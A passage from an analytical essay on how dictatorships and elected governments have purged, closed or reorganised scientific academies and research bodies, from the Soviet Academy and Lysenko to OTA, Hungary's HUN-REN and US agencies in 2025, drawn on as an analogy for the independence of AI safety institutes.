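The Soviet case is closer to what the theory predicts. *Expedient Catastrophe*, an article on the crisis of 1929, notes that the old imperial Academy of Sciences in Leningrad kept some of its independence for a decade after the 1917 revolution. The government took control in stages. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, it placed the Academy under the Council of People's Commissars, in effect the cabinet, in 1925, imposed new regulations in 1927 and pressed it to elect communists in 1928.

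In January 1929 members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences voted down three communist candidates. They reversed the decision in February under extreme pressure, but the first vote had already given the government an excuse to purge the Academy. A panel under the official Yuri Figatner went to Leningrad and had removed 128 permanent staff by the end of the year. The authorities then fabricated charges that scholars were plotting to overthrow the government and restore the monarchy, in order to get rid of intellectual opposition.

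Officially, the campaign was meant to make science useful. The party rejected "pure science" and wanted new "red" specialists to replace people who worked for the regime but kept their distance from its values. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov 1996) describes how the party also dramatically increased funding, posts and research institutes. The police might arrest a physicist's professor in the same year that the physicist received a laboratory. This looks a lot like the combination of bribery and fear in Guriev and Treisman's model, but it relied much more on fear.

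The help came largely from younger radicals, who attacked the heads of their institutes, and the authorities often took their side. The pressure varied by field. In the social sciences there was an open fight over communist candidates. In physics, Kojevnikov listed who had won seats between 1928 and 1932 and found that four of the five full members each represented a major institute and had each secured three junior seats for close colleagues and pupils. He thinks the results reflected a quiet bargain among senior physicists more than outside interference. After the police arrested one of the four, Pyotr Lazarev, in March 1931, the Academy promoted his pupil Sergei Vavilov to full membership, probably to restore the balance.

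The Academy survived in name and grew. The government moved it to Moscow in 1934 and later added many industrial research institutes, until it served as a substitute for a ministry of science. According to Graham's *The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, 1927-1932* (2015, first published in 1967), no other research organisation dominates its country's science to the same degree. A new charter alone would count as direction, but the repeated vote and the invented conspiracy make this a case of state capture.

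### How the 1948 session outlawed genetics

Trofim Lysenko was an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics and taught that organisms could inherit characteristics their parents had acquired. Party officials liked him because he promised enormous harvests, though he never delivered them. By the late 1930s he was president of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which was separate from the Academy of Sciences. Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet geneticist, died in prison in 1943.

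Even so, Lysenko nearly lost. After the war the party encouraged scholars to hold "creative disputes" and to practise "critique and self-critique", a ritual in which subordinates attacked a local boss while a higher official refereed. The boss was not allowed to defend himself and had to repent. Geneticists took the opportunity to write to the party's Central Committee and organise meetings to criticise Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, spoke in their support.

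The rules of the ritual did not allow Lysenko to object to criticism from below, so he wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov. The complaint led Zhdanov to repent, and Lysenko began preparing a session of his own academy for August. He worried most that the Academy of Sciences, which also had authority over biology, might interfere. He kept the preparations secret, and according to Kojevnikov, most of his critics missed the meeting and only a few dissenters spoke.

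Stalin edited Lysenko's main speech himself. According to *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history of Stalin's interventions in science, Lysenko's draft claimed that all science was class-based, and Stalin wrote beside it, "Ha ha! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" Towards the end of the session Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. The audience stood and applauded, and his opponents recanted one after another.

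The session followed the form of a party congress, in which members could argue before the vote but not after it. No statute banned genetics, but an official resolution with Stalin's approval was as good as a law. Within three weeks the Academy of Sciences' ruling board met to repent its "neutrality" and replaced the head of its biology division, Leon Orbeli. Sergei Vavilov, now the Academy's president, chaired the meeting and repented too, but he arranged for Orbeli's job to go to a more neutral biologist, Aleksandr Oparin, instead of Lysenko, the obvious candidate. Lysenko's "Michurinist biology", which he named after a Russian plant breeder, replaced genetics and remained dominant until the 1960s.

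Historians differ about why Stalin backed Lysenko. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), emphasised the failures of Soviet farming and officials' appetite for quick remedies. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), gave more weight to the Cold War, which made a distinctively Soviet biology attractive. On either account, the case meets the replaceability condition, because Lysenko had followers ready to fill the geneticists' posts and Stalin seems to have believed that they could do the job. In terms of the earlier worked example, Stalin badly overestimated k, the share of the research's quality that would survive.

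### The physics meeting that never took place

Physicists had their own institutional feud. Professors at Moscow University resented that the Academy's institutes had most of the prestige and resources. After the August session, the university physicists decided to attack.

In November 1948 officials drafted a letter to the Central Committee, in the names of the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, asking for a conference on "idealism" in physics. In Soviet philosophy, idealism was the error of making reality depend on the mind, and critics saw it in Western interpretations of quantum mechanics. Vavilov added a phrase that gave the Academy of Sciences a part in the proceedings. He wanted to avoid a repeat of Lysenko's victory, which had happened partly because the Academy had been unable to react in time.

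An organising committee then rehearsed the conference for three months. Over forty-one sessions, its members vetted speeches and told physicists whom to criticise and what to repent. The university side turned up at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as much. By mid-March 1949 the committee had printed invitations, agreed quotas for 600 participants and drafted a resolution. The draft accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West, and Pyotr Kapitza of "cosmopolitanism", a charge the authorities mostly aimed at Jews, though Kapitza was not Jewish.

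The conference was due to open on 21 March but did not. On 2 April the minister proposed a new date in May, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of the party's propaganda department recommended a postponement without naming a date, and the Central Committee's Secretariat agreed. By October an official was filing the papers with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the conference.

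### Did the bomb save physics?

In the popular explanation, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, warned that the conference would wreck his work. Lavrenty Beria, the senior party leader who supervised the project, told Stalin, who replied, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." David Holloway accepted the story in his history of the Soviet bomb, and reviews such as The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995) brought it to a wider public.

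The anecdote rests on physicists' recollections, which vary. In one version Beria proposes a purge and Kurchatov talks him out of it, while in another Kurchatov warns Stalin himself. Kojevnikov found "no documentary support" for any of it. He adds that nobody could safely tell a Soviet leader that true philosophy might harm true physics, and that Kurchatov had little standing in March 1949 because he did not test a bomb until that August. The recorded decision came from the Secretariat, and there is no evidence that either Beria or Stalin took part.

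Kojevnikov suspects an intrigue by Vavilov, who had another item on the Secretariat's agenda that day and was apparently in the room. This is also a guess, but it fits the documents better. Other historians have proposed that officials feared for the secrecy of the bomb project, or that the Academy's physicists were winning the argument in the committee's last sessions.

The missing documents are inconclusive, since Stalin could cancel a conference by telephone. According to Baxter, Pollock also found no explicit reason for the cancellation in the records, but Baxter thinks it was obviously because the Soviets could not build a bomb without quantum physics. Holloway also argued that Stalin and Beria knew from their spies that the Americans had used Western physics to build theirs.

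There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the bomb project protected people and theories well before anyone called off the meeting. The committee's records show that its members did not criticise anyone who worked on the bomb, and that nobody accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. But if Kojevnikov is right about the draft resolution, physics never faced the fate of genetics. The conference would have humiliated several eminent people, many of them Jewish, and moved power towards the university, though physicists would have gone on teaching relativity. In Baxter's gloomier summary of Pollock, many of the committee's members expected the supporters of relativity and quantum mechanics to be routed.

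The two sciences also differed in ways unrelated to weapons. Unlike Lysenko, the university physicists did not control an academy that could pass a resolution, and they had no leader with his record of getting Stalin's support. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, credited physics' survival of an earlier ideological attack to courageous physicists and the absence of "ambitious charlatans" among them. That attack came before anyone knew that a bomb was possible, so something else must have protected physicists at the time.

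The bomb quite likely helped physics in 1949. Kurchatov's warning may have led to the cancellation of the conference, but the evidence for this is poor.

### Usefulness as protection

Werner Heisenberg's case is a clearer test because a letter records why the head of the SS, the Nazi party's security force, protected him. In July 1937 the SS newspaper called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. Johannes Stark, a Nobel laureate, was behind the attack. He was a leader of the "Aryan physics" movement, which rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. Heisenberg appealed to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, and his mother, who knew Himmler's mother, helped deliver the appeal. The SS investigated him for about a year. Ludwig Prandtl, an aerodynamics expert whose work mattered to the air force, spoke up for him, and Himmler cleared him in July 1938. Himmler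 wrote to his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, that Germany could not spare a fairly young man who could train a new generation.

Himmler himself gave Heisenberg's usefulness as the reason for protecting him. This had nothing to do with an atomic bomb, because German chemists did not discover nuclear fission until December 1938. Heisenberg also needed a family connection and an influential friend to get this protection, and the protection was limited. Himmler advised him to keep the physics separate from the people who had discovered it, and the Munich professorship he wanted went to a supporter of Aryan physics.

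Soviet scientists also needed patrons. The police arrested Landau in 1938 and released him a year later because Kapitza vouched for him to the leadership. Kapitza later quarrelled with Beria and lost his institute in 1946, but he survived and eventually returned to favour.

In China, even weapons work did not guarantee scientists' safety during the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and among educated people. The missile ministry split into rival factions, and in June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a specialist in missile materials. The premier, Zhou Enlai, then ordered officials to list important scientists to protect. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, a founder of the satellite programme, killed himself after prolonged persecution. In 1999 the Chinese government gave both men posthumous medals for their part in building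 the country's bombs, missiles and satellites.

Mao and Zhou had good reason to keep Yao alive, but they did not control the people who attacked him. In the models, the ruler weighs V, the value of an expert's knowledge, before he acts. The men who beat Yao in 1968 did not weigh it, and he was dead by the time Zhou intervened. The bomb and satellite programmes still produced a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. A government can apparently lose some of its best people and get the weapon anyway, which weakens its incentive to protect any one of them.

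Usefulness protects scientists, but less reliably than physicists' stories suggest. It helped when a powerful person knew about the scientist, believed that nobody else could do the work, and could stop the attacks. It did little for people the government persecuted on principle. Haber, for example, could not have kept his Jewish staff, though he could perhaps have kept his own job.

### The cases that nobody wrote up

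These are all famous cases of attacks, so they can't show on their own what made a research body more likely to be attacked. That requires a comparison with the bodies that were left alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dictators controlled 200 research bodies and attacked 20, of which 16 had a single funder. If 144 of the 180 bodies left alone also had a single funder, the rate of attack was 10% with a single funder (16 of 160) and 10% without (4 of 40), so having a single funder made no difference. If only 64 of the 180 did, the rates for the same 20 attacks were 20% (16 of 80) and about 3% (4 of 120), so it made a large difference.

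Soviet science gives some idea of how many cases are missing. Kojevnikov counts five large ideological discussions that attracted Stalin's attention, in biology, linguistics, philosophy, physiology and political economy, and hundreds of smaller ones that politicians mostly ignored. The effects ranged from extremely damaging to positive, and in many cases were irrelevant. Even the large discussions did not follow a consistent line. Two years after backing Lysenko's home-grown biology, Stalin rejected its equivalent in linguistics and supported a traditional, international school, the opposite of what the genetics case alone would suggest.

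*Why Was Lina Shtern Not Executed?* (2024) observes that studies of Stalin's science policy have concentrated on the quacks he promoted and the scientists who suffered for it. Shtern, a physiologist, was publicly denounced in a campaign in 1948–49, then tried in secret with other members of a Jewish wartime committee, and she alone survived. People have often said that Stalin spared her because he hoped her research would prolong his life, but no document supports this. The article points instead to the leadership's commitment to competing with the West in science and technology. That would make her another scientist spared for being useful, though this explanation is inferred from policy rather than from any order to spare her.

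Survivors also shape the historical record. Physicists who survived Stalin's rule repeated for decades the flattering explanation that their science had been too important to touch, while colleagues who were shot left no memoirs. When an organisation survives by conceding early, there may be no open conflict to record. The physicists' bargain over Academy seats in 1928–32 is known only because Kojevnikov sorted the election results by institute and noticed that the seats were evenly divided.

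Scientists could also influence politicians, as Kojevnikov (1999) argues. They had real access to political decisions, though they could not easily say so in acceptable Soviet language. An academician who privately talked an official out of a purge had good reason not to record it. Such conversations may have saved more institutes than the atomic bomb did, or hardly any, and historians cannot tell which from the surviving cases.

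## How elected governments have closed or reorganised scientific bodies

Elected governments leave a better record of their disputes with scientists than dictators do, because opponents can call hearings and newspapers can print what officials said. Elected governments also sometimes lose these disputes. In 1953 an American cabinet secretary dismissed the head of a government laboratory after an unwelcome test result, but reinstated him within five months.

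### The battery additive AD-X2

The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, later became NIST, the parent of the US institute. In 1947 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling a battery powder called AD-X2. According to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024), he claimed that it could double or triple the life of a car battery. The bureau had first condemned such powders in 1925, according to *Political currents* (Martin, 2025). AD-X2 was a familiar mixture of magnesium and sodium sulphates, but Ritchie insisted that it was different and found senators to take up his case.

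The bureau tested the powder, AD-X2, several times. In May 1952 the director, Allen Astin, personally supervised a trial using a procedure that Ritchie had said would show its merits. Some batteries received AD-X2 and others did not, and according to Astin even Ritchie could not tell them apart afterwards. Ritchie still had thousands of satisfied customers, and the bureau's scientists suspected that the instructions on the packet were the reason. Users were supposed to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder.

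In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, barred Ritchie's company from the mail for fraud. The order lasted three days before President Eisenhower's commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, persuaded the Post Office to suspend it. Eisenhower had just taken office after promising to help small businesses, and Weeks had been a director of a company that had used AD-X2 and liked it.

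On 4 March Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the bureau, barred it from giving the public any information about battery additives. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* describes how a Commerce official phoned the bureau's head of publications and told him to burn every copy of its circular on the subject. They agreed to lock the copies away instead, and a colleague photographed the underlying data in case it disappeared. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

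Weeks had a reasonable argument. He told a Senate committee that the bureau was not supposed to approve or condemn products, yet its findings could keep a product off the market and brand the seller a fraud. If it made a mistake, a small firm could not fight back. He also believed that a new administration had the right to choose its officials. The law allowed this, because the director served at the president's pleasure, but no earlier administration had used that power against the bureau. Weeks added that the bureau's scientists were not objective enough because they "discount entirely the play of the market place". Many people took him to mean that laboratories should produce results that politicians and businessmen liked.

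Weeks gave his reasons in public and broke no law. But Sheaffer's publication ban covered only findings about battery additives, so it fails the test of equal treatment. For a few weeks the case was fairly plain suppression, combining control of publication with a change of leadership.

### How Astin kept his job

The protest began on the day the news broke. A former president of the American Physical Society, who suspected political interference, called Enrico Fermi, then the society's president, and within days several scientific societies were organising. A column attacking the dismissal appeared in some 300 newspapers. The press had until then mostly portrayed Ritchie as a small businessman bullied by the government, but it now portrayed Astin as the victim.

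The bureau's staff were harder for Weeks to ignore than the editorials, because nearly 400 of them threatened to resign. Some of them designed fuzes and guided missiles and had plenty of better-paid offers from industry. On 13 April the head of that work warned in a memorandum that the weapons divisions would be "completely impotent in less than a year" unless the matter was resolved fairly.

Weeks had promised an outside evaluation of the bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Bronk also sat on the bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outside scientists that Congress had created to inspect the bureau every year and report to the secretary. In *Allen V. Astin*, Schooley writes that Weeks gave way because the committee demanded it. On 17 April, the day before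 the resignation was to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would stay for the time being.

Martin found that the committee's members were unsure Astin was right for the job and at first considered using the row to install someone they preferred. Their support had little to do with affection for him, and by May one of them was writing that "Astin is now a symbol rather than anything else".

Two outside reviews followed. By August, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had briefed Weeks on his continuing study of the bureau's work as a whole. Weeks had also asked the Visiting Committee for a list of possible successors, and its members had unanimously told him to keep Astin. On 21 August, Weeks announced that Astin would stay permanently. The other review, by a committee under Zay Jeffries, a retired General Electric executive, examined the battery tests for the Academy.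 Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the committee called the tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". The committee delivered its report on 30 October, too late to have led to Astin's reinstatement, though people often credit it.

The scientists never convinced the politicians about the battery powder AD-X2. At hearings in June, Senator Edward Thye, who chaired the committee, kept asking how so many hard-headed businessmen could be fools. Astin answered that fleet owners should test AD-X2 by putting it in half of their batteries and comparing the two halves, which none of them had done. The Post Office cancelled the fraud order the day before Weeks announced his decision, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie's company. Martin concludes that the scientists' victory was political and institutional rather than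 factual.

That victory was incomplete. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing the bureau's publications about battery additives. In his August statement, which Physics Today printed, Weeks took over all non-technical policy on testing commercial products, as Kelly's committee had advised. The bureau also lost its fuze and missile divisions to the Army and Navy that September. They accounted for over a third of its staff and more than half of its $50 million budget, according to NIST's *The Crucial Decade*. The transfer was apparently meant to protect basic research rather than to punish the bureau. Kelly's committee thought that weapons work was crowding out that research, and many of the bureau's scientists agreed. But the people whose threat to leave had worried the government most now worked for the Army and Navy, so the next director would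 have had less bargaining power.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has also closed a scientific body of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office by statute in 1972 because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from health care to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A board of members from both parties and chambers oversaw it.

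In 1995 a new Republican majority in the US Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, apart from a final sum for an orderly closure. Congress did not repeal the statute setting out the office's duties and powers, which remained in law after the staff had gone.

Republican leaders had promised smaller government and wanted to start with Congress. Critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated work that other agencies, the National Academies or universities could do. They also complained that its reports took too long for legislators who had to vote within weeks, and that some were biased. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counters that the office cost little and that closing it left members less able to deal with complicated subjects, which arguably gave lobbyists more influence.

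The complaint about bias went back at least to 1984, when an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Some Republicans held it against the office for years. Republicans had no majority in the House until 1995, so the delay does not rule out revenge. However, the same Congress also cut other legislative staff, and it left 750 OTA documents in libraries, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to hide the findings.

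OTA's closure weakens one of the assumptions behind the five conditions, that a body is safer if only a legislature can change its founding statute. The legislature itself closed OTA, and did so without changing the statute. Legislatures vote on the budget every year, so a majority can close an office by leaving out its funding.

The surviving statute made it legally easy to bring OTA back. Congress would need only to fund it and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 spending bill, but the final act provided nothing. Congress preferred to build up the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA's total of 750 includes workshop proceedings and short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap still suggests that the promised substitutes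 were slow to arrive.

### New members in Turkey, new landlords in Russia

Until 2011 the Turkish Academy of Sciences, founded in 1993, elected its own members. In August that year the cabinet changed this by a decree with the force of law, using temporary powers that parliament had granted it to reorganise public bodies. Under the decree, the cabinet and the Council of Higher Education, the state body that supervises universities, would each appoint a third of the members, and academicians would elect the remaining third. In November, after protests at home and abroad, the government transferred the cabinet's share to the state research council, TÜBİTAK, which also had little independence from the government.

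The government said the change would make a small, closed academy larger and more representative, and the decree raised the membership limit to 300. This explains the new limit better than the new appointment rules, because an academy can grow without officials choosing its members. Dozens of academicians resigned, but the government did not restore the old rules. Some of those who resigned founded a private society, the Science Academy, that November.

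This method achieves much of what a purge does without any dismissals. In Turkey it harmed research less than it might have, because the academy mostly gave advice and honours and did not run large laboratories.

The Russian Academy of Sciences ran several hundred institutes, which it had inherited from its Soviet predecessor along with a great deal of valuable land. In late June 2013, a few weeks after the academicians elected the physicist Vladimir Fortov as president, the government sent parliament a bill to dissolve the Academy and set up a new one that would absorb the separate medical and agricultural academies. Deputies passed the first two readings in about a week. Scientists demonstrated, and some senior academicians said they would refuse to join the new body. Parliament then dropped the dissolution but kept the merger, and Vladimir Putin signed the law in September.

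The law gave the Russian Academy of Sciences' institutes and their property to a new Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations. Officials said the Academy was ageing and managed its property inefficiently, and that scientists should be free to do research instead of managing buildings. Many Russian scientists agreed that the Academy needed reform. Critics suspected officials of wanting the land, and pointed out that whoever pays an institute's staff and approves its plans can decide what it studies.

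The government abolished the new agency in 2018, but it moved the institutes to a new science ministry instead of returning them to the Academy. The first minister had previously run the agency. By then the government had also gained the power to approve candidates for the Academy's presidency. It is doubtful that Russia's government counts as elected, since no opposition party had a realistic chance of winning the country's elections in 2013. No later government has therefore had the chance to undo the reform, as Hungary's now has.

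### Hungary takes the institutes and prepares to return them

Viktor Orbán's government took the research institutes away from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in 2019. Parliament passed a law that moved them to a new state-controlled network, now called HUN-REN. The minister responsible, László Palkovics, said the country needed more innovation and a better economic return on its research money. The Academy kept its members, its name and the buildings, which the institutes continued to use.

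444.hu's *Valódi tudományos autonómiát, szakmai önállóságot és az Orbán alatt központosított tudomány decentralizálását* (2026) describes the removal as close to an ultimatum, followed by strong centralisation. The government later transferred four research centres from HUN-REN to Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, although it had promised not to break up the network. The centres covered the humanities, the social sciences, linguistics, and economics and regional studies. The humanities and social science institutes had been under political attack.

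The news site 444.hu is strongly critical of Orbán but reports that his governments attempted a real reform of the system and promised considerable extra money. Researchers' pay rose somewhat, but many still took home only 300,000 to 400,000 forints a month, while HUN-REN's president and chief executive each earned nine million, according to 444.hu's *A Fidesz úgy maga ellen fordította a magyar tudományt* (2026).

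In the same article János Kertész, a physicist and member of the Academy, said that the previous government had in effect waged war on it and had separated the institutes without a plan for what would come next. He thought the main reason was that Orbán's system could not tolerate autonomy of any kind, rather than science policy. If he is right, an institute could not have protected itself by avoiding awkward findings. Kertész was on the losing side of the dispute, but the government's treatment of the universities supports him to some extent. It moved many of them from direct state ownership into foundations, and the European Union then excluded them from student exchanges and research grants because of how the government had made the change.

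Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the election of 12 April 2026. Nine days later, 444.hu reported that the heads of 13 institutes had jointly asked the incoming government, led by the Tisza party, to decentralise HUN-REN and give the Academy founder's rights over it. Founder's rights are the legal powers of the body that establishes an institution. The heads also wanted the institutes' annual funding to go through the Academy's part of the state budget. But they asked that the institutes keep their organisational independence if they returned to the Academy, and many researchers did not want the old system back unchanged.

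In June the new government agreed that the institutes belonged with the Academy (Bódog, 2026, *A kormány szerint is az Akadémiánál a kutatóhálózat helye*). Its science ministry and the Academy settled a timetable on 14 July. The ministry would publish a draft law for consultation in early September, and the law could take effect by the end of October (24.hu, 2026, *Októberben egyesülhet újra a kutatóhálózat az Akadémia alatt*). The plan would reunite about 4,000 HUN-REN staff with some 1,200 from the four centres that had gone to the university. The network's 2026 budget is 85 billion forints. The ministry also asked HUN-REN's leaders not to obstruct the change, which suggests that it expected resistance from them.

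The ministry and the Academy decided to transfer the founder's rights directly because they feared the institutes might lose some EU funds if the state held the rights even briefly, according to Népszava's *Október végére az MTA alá kerülhet az egységes kutatóhálózat*. Without that risk, a government could more easily have kept the rights for a while and grown used to having them.

This took seven years and a change of government. The new arrangement will depend on a statute, as the old one did in 2019, so a future majority could take the institutes away again.

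### Two American research bodies in 2025–26

The second Trump administration acted against two bodies whose work was directly relevant to its policies. The Office of Research and Development, the scientific arm of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had about 1,500 staff and studied air pollution, drinking water and toxic chemicals. The agency used its findings to justify regulations. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the office and lay off staff. Some scientists would move to other parts of the agency, including a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions under the administrator, Lee Zeldin.

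Zeldin cited efficiency and responsible use of taxpayers' money. The EPA put the savings from all its staff cuts at nearly $750 million. Democrats in Congress and many former EPA scientists said the closure would leave regulators without independent evidence. The administration was also repealing environmental rules, and chemical manufacturers had complained for years that one of the office's programmes overstated the dangers of their products. Both the government and the industry therefore had reason to want the office closed, though that does not prove capture. Scientists in the new office report to the administrator's own office, which makes them easier for him to direct than a separate research arm with its own laboratories.

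The government gave a different reason for planning to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. A consortium of universities runs the centre, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, provides most of its money. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the NSF would dismantle the centre. He called the centre "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country" and said that vital work such as weather research would move elsewhere.

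Vought openly linked the decision to the centre's findings rather than presenting it as a way to save money. Some Colorado politicians suspected another motive, because President Trump was then quarrelling with the state over its imprisonment of Tina Peters, a former county clerk and a supporter of his. Both motives could have played a part. In January 2026 the NSF invited proposals for restructuring the centre and its facilities. The plan was then at the consultation stage, and the consortium was still in place.

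Neither body had won a reversal by early 2026. The EPA's office is harder to restore because it had begun to lose its staff, and toxicologists who find other jobs don't usually come back when the government changes.

### Which conditions recur

| Body | Government's reason | Instrument | Outcome | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Unfairness to a small firm | Change of leadership, publication control | Director stayed, secretary took over testing policy | Dismissal yes, publication ban apparently not |
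| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Cost, duplication, alleged bias | End of funding | Closure | No |
| Turkish Academy of Sciences, 2011 | Larger, more representative academy | New appointment rules | Resignations and a rival society | No |
| Russian Academy of Sciences, 2013 | Inefficiency | Transfer of institutes and property | State control of the institutes | No |
| Hungarian Academy of Sciences, 2019 | Innovation, return on public money | Transfer of institutes | Centralisation, four centres split off | Planned, with a law due in October 2026 |
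| EPA research office, 2025 | Efficiency, cost | Reorganisation and lay-offs | Closure, with a new office under the administrator | Not by early 2026 |
| US National Center for Atmospheric Research, 2025–26 | Alleged climate alarmism | Break-up through its funder | Consultation on restructuring | Not by early 2026 |

Every body in the table depended heavily on one government for its money or its legal existence. This is weak evidence that dependence makes interference more likely, because most public laboratories that governments leave alone are also heavily dependent on one government. Fewer cases than the theory predicts involved findings that contradicted a flagship policy. The atmospheric centre's findings clearly did, the EPA's probably did, and the AD-X2 findings arguably did, since the policy there was to side with small business. In Turkey, Russia and Hungary, the governments seem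 to have objected more to the academies' independence than to any particular result.

An ally who can withhold something the government wants is probably more useful to a scientific body than many who can only protest. Foreign academies protested on behalf of the Turkish and Russian academicians, who won only minor concessions. American physicists succeeded in 1953 because some of them could deny Weeks the missile designers and respectable review he wanted. Hungary's institutes had no such leverage over Orbán.

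Governments also tend to separate the research they want from other research. Vought proposed to keep the weather research while breaking up the centre that did it, and Orbán's government kept the natural sciences in its network while moving the humanities and social sciences out. Scientists may therefore not be protected by having colleagues whose work the government finds useful.

The Office of Technology Assessment fits worst. No recent finding had embarrassed the new majority, which did not try to keep the office's knowledge for itself. The closure also comes closest to passing all four tests of legitimate direction, because the majority argued for it in public, voted on it lawfully, cut other staff as well and left universities free to do similar work. The earlier worked example cannot easily explain the closure because it omits the cost of keeping a body open. If that cost is c, a ruler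 prefers dissolution to publishing when c is greater than V − C + d. Congress thought the office's advice was worth little to it, so V was low. C was probably close to zero, and voters who wanted smaller government may have welcomed the closure, which would make d negative. With those values, a ruler would prefer to close even an inexpensive office whose reports were harmless.

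## What cross-national data and agency records show

Political scientists have assembled data on universities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and American government agencies. Unlike the famous cases, the data include institutions that governments left alone. None of the researchers was studying AI safety research, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

### Universities

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) measures how free academics are in practice, regardless of their legal protections. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg compile it from the judgements of 2,357 country experts. The experts rate freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange findings, freedom of academic and cultural expression, the autonomy of institutions, and campus integrity (the absence of surveillance and security intrusions).

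For autonomy, each expert chooses a level from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Some experts are stricter than others, so a simple average would partly depend on who rated which country. The compilers instead use a statistical model that estimates each expert's strictness and reliability along with each country's score. If one expert gives a country 3 and another gives it 2, and the second also rates other countries lower than colleagues do, much of the gap is probably due to strictness. If the two usually agree, the country's score is more uncertain. The overall index runs from 0 to 1.

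Between 2015 and 2025, academic freedom fell in 50 countries and rose in 9. The compilers count a change only if it is at least 0.1 and the uncertainty ranges for the two years do not overlap. Institutional autonomy fared slightly better than the other four components, but it still fell in 43 countries. In 21 of those, including Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland, it had been very well protected in 2015, though countries with high scores have more room to fall.

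American universities' autonomy score fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025, roughly from "substantial" to "moderate". State governments began the decline in 2020, and it steepened in 2025, when the federal government froze grants and attached political conditions to funding. Universities in Hungary, India and Turkey lost autonomy more gradually.

According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Academic Freedom Index 2025* (2025), the previous edition of the index pointed to electoral success by anti-pluralist parties, roughly those that do not accept their opponents as legitimate, as a precursor to decline in academic freedom. The dates fit this only in part. Hungary's decline began in 2010, the year Orbán returned to power. But India's began in 2013, a year before Narendra Modi became prime minister, and Turkey's began when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had already governed for about eight years.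 Declines therefore do not seem to require such an election victory, or always to follow one promptly.

Across 179 countries, institutional autonomy and individuals' freedom to research and teach have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compilers take this as evidence that autonomous universities protect their staff. That may well be true, but the correlation could be high even if autonomy protected nobody, because repressive governments tend to attack both, and experts who think badly of a country may mark it down on both.

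Expert ratings can also reflect press coverage. A president's quarrel with Harvard makes news worldwide, but experts may not notice when a ministry quietly stops renewing contracts at a provincial institute. Scores can also change between editions because new experts join and existing ones revise their ratings. The number of countries in decline rose from 34 in the 2025 edition to 50, but this does not show that 16 more countries deteriorated in a year.

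The main limitation of the Academic Freedom Index for studying AI safety institutes is that it covers universities, so Britain's score would hardly change if UK AISI stopped publishing.

### Non-governmental organisations

Research on NGOs applies more closely to the non-profits that study AI risk. Governments can restrict an NGO by law, for example by slowing registration, limiting foreign funding or banning "political" activity. They can also use force against its staff.

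Much of this research concerns foreign funding. Christensen and Weinstein (2013), in *Defunding Dissent*, combined data from nearly 100 countries with case studies from East Africa and the former Soviet Union. Twenty countries had restricted foreign funding since 2002. Governments tended to do so when they felt vulnerable to challenges at home, though fear of foreign retaliation could deter them.

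Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, studied 153 low- and middle-income countries, of which 39 passed restrictive NGO laws between 1993 and 2012. Summarising their estimates in OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, they wrote that a government receiving $2.1 billion a year in aid, about three times the average for the restricting countries, was 6% more likely to pass such a law, and 11% more likely when a nationally competitive election coincided with that much aid. They argue that rulers see foreign-funded groups as allies of the opposition, and that a newly re-elected government has an opportunity to weaken both.

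The size of these effects is hard to judge because the summary does not make clear whether the risk rises by 6% of its existing level or by six percentage points. Thirty-nine laws in 153 countries over 20 years is a risk of about 1.3% per country per year. A 6% increase in that risk would be barely noticeable, while an increase of six percentage points would make it more than five times as high. Dupuy and colleagues call the effect of aid modest.

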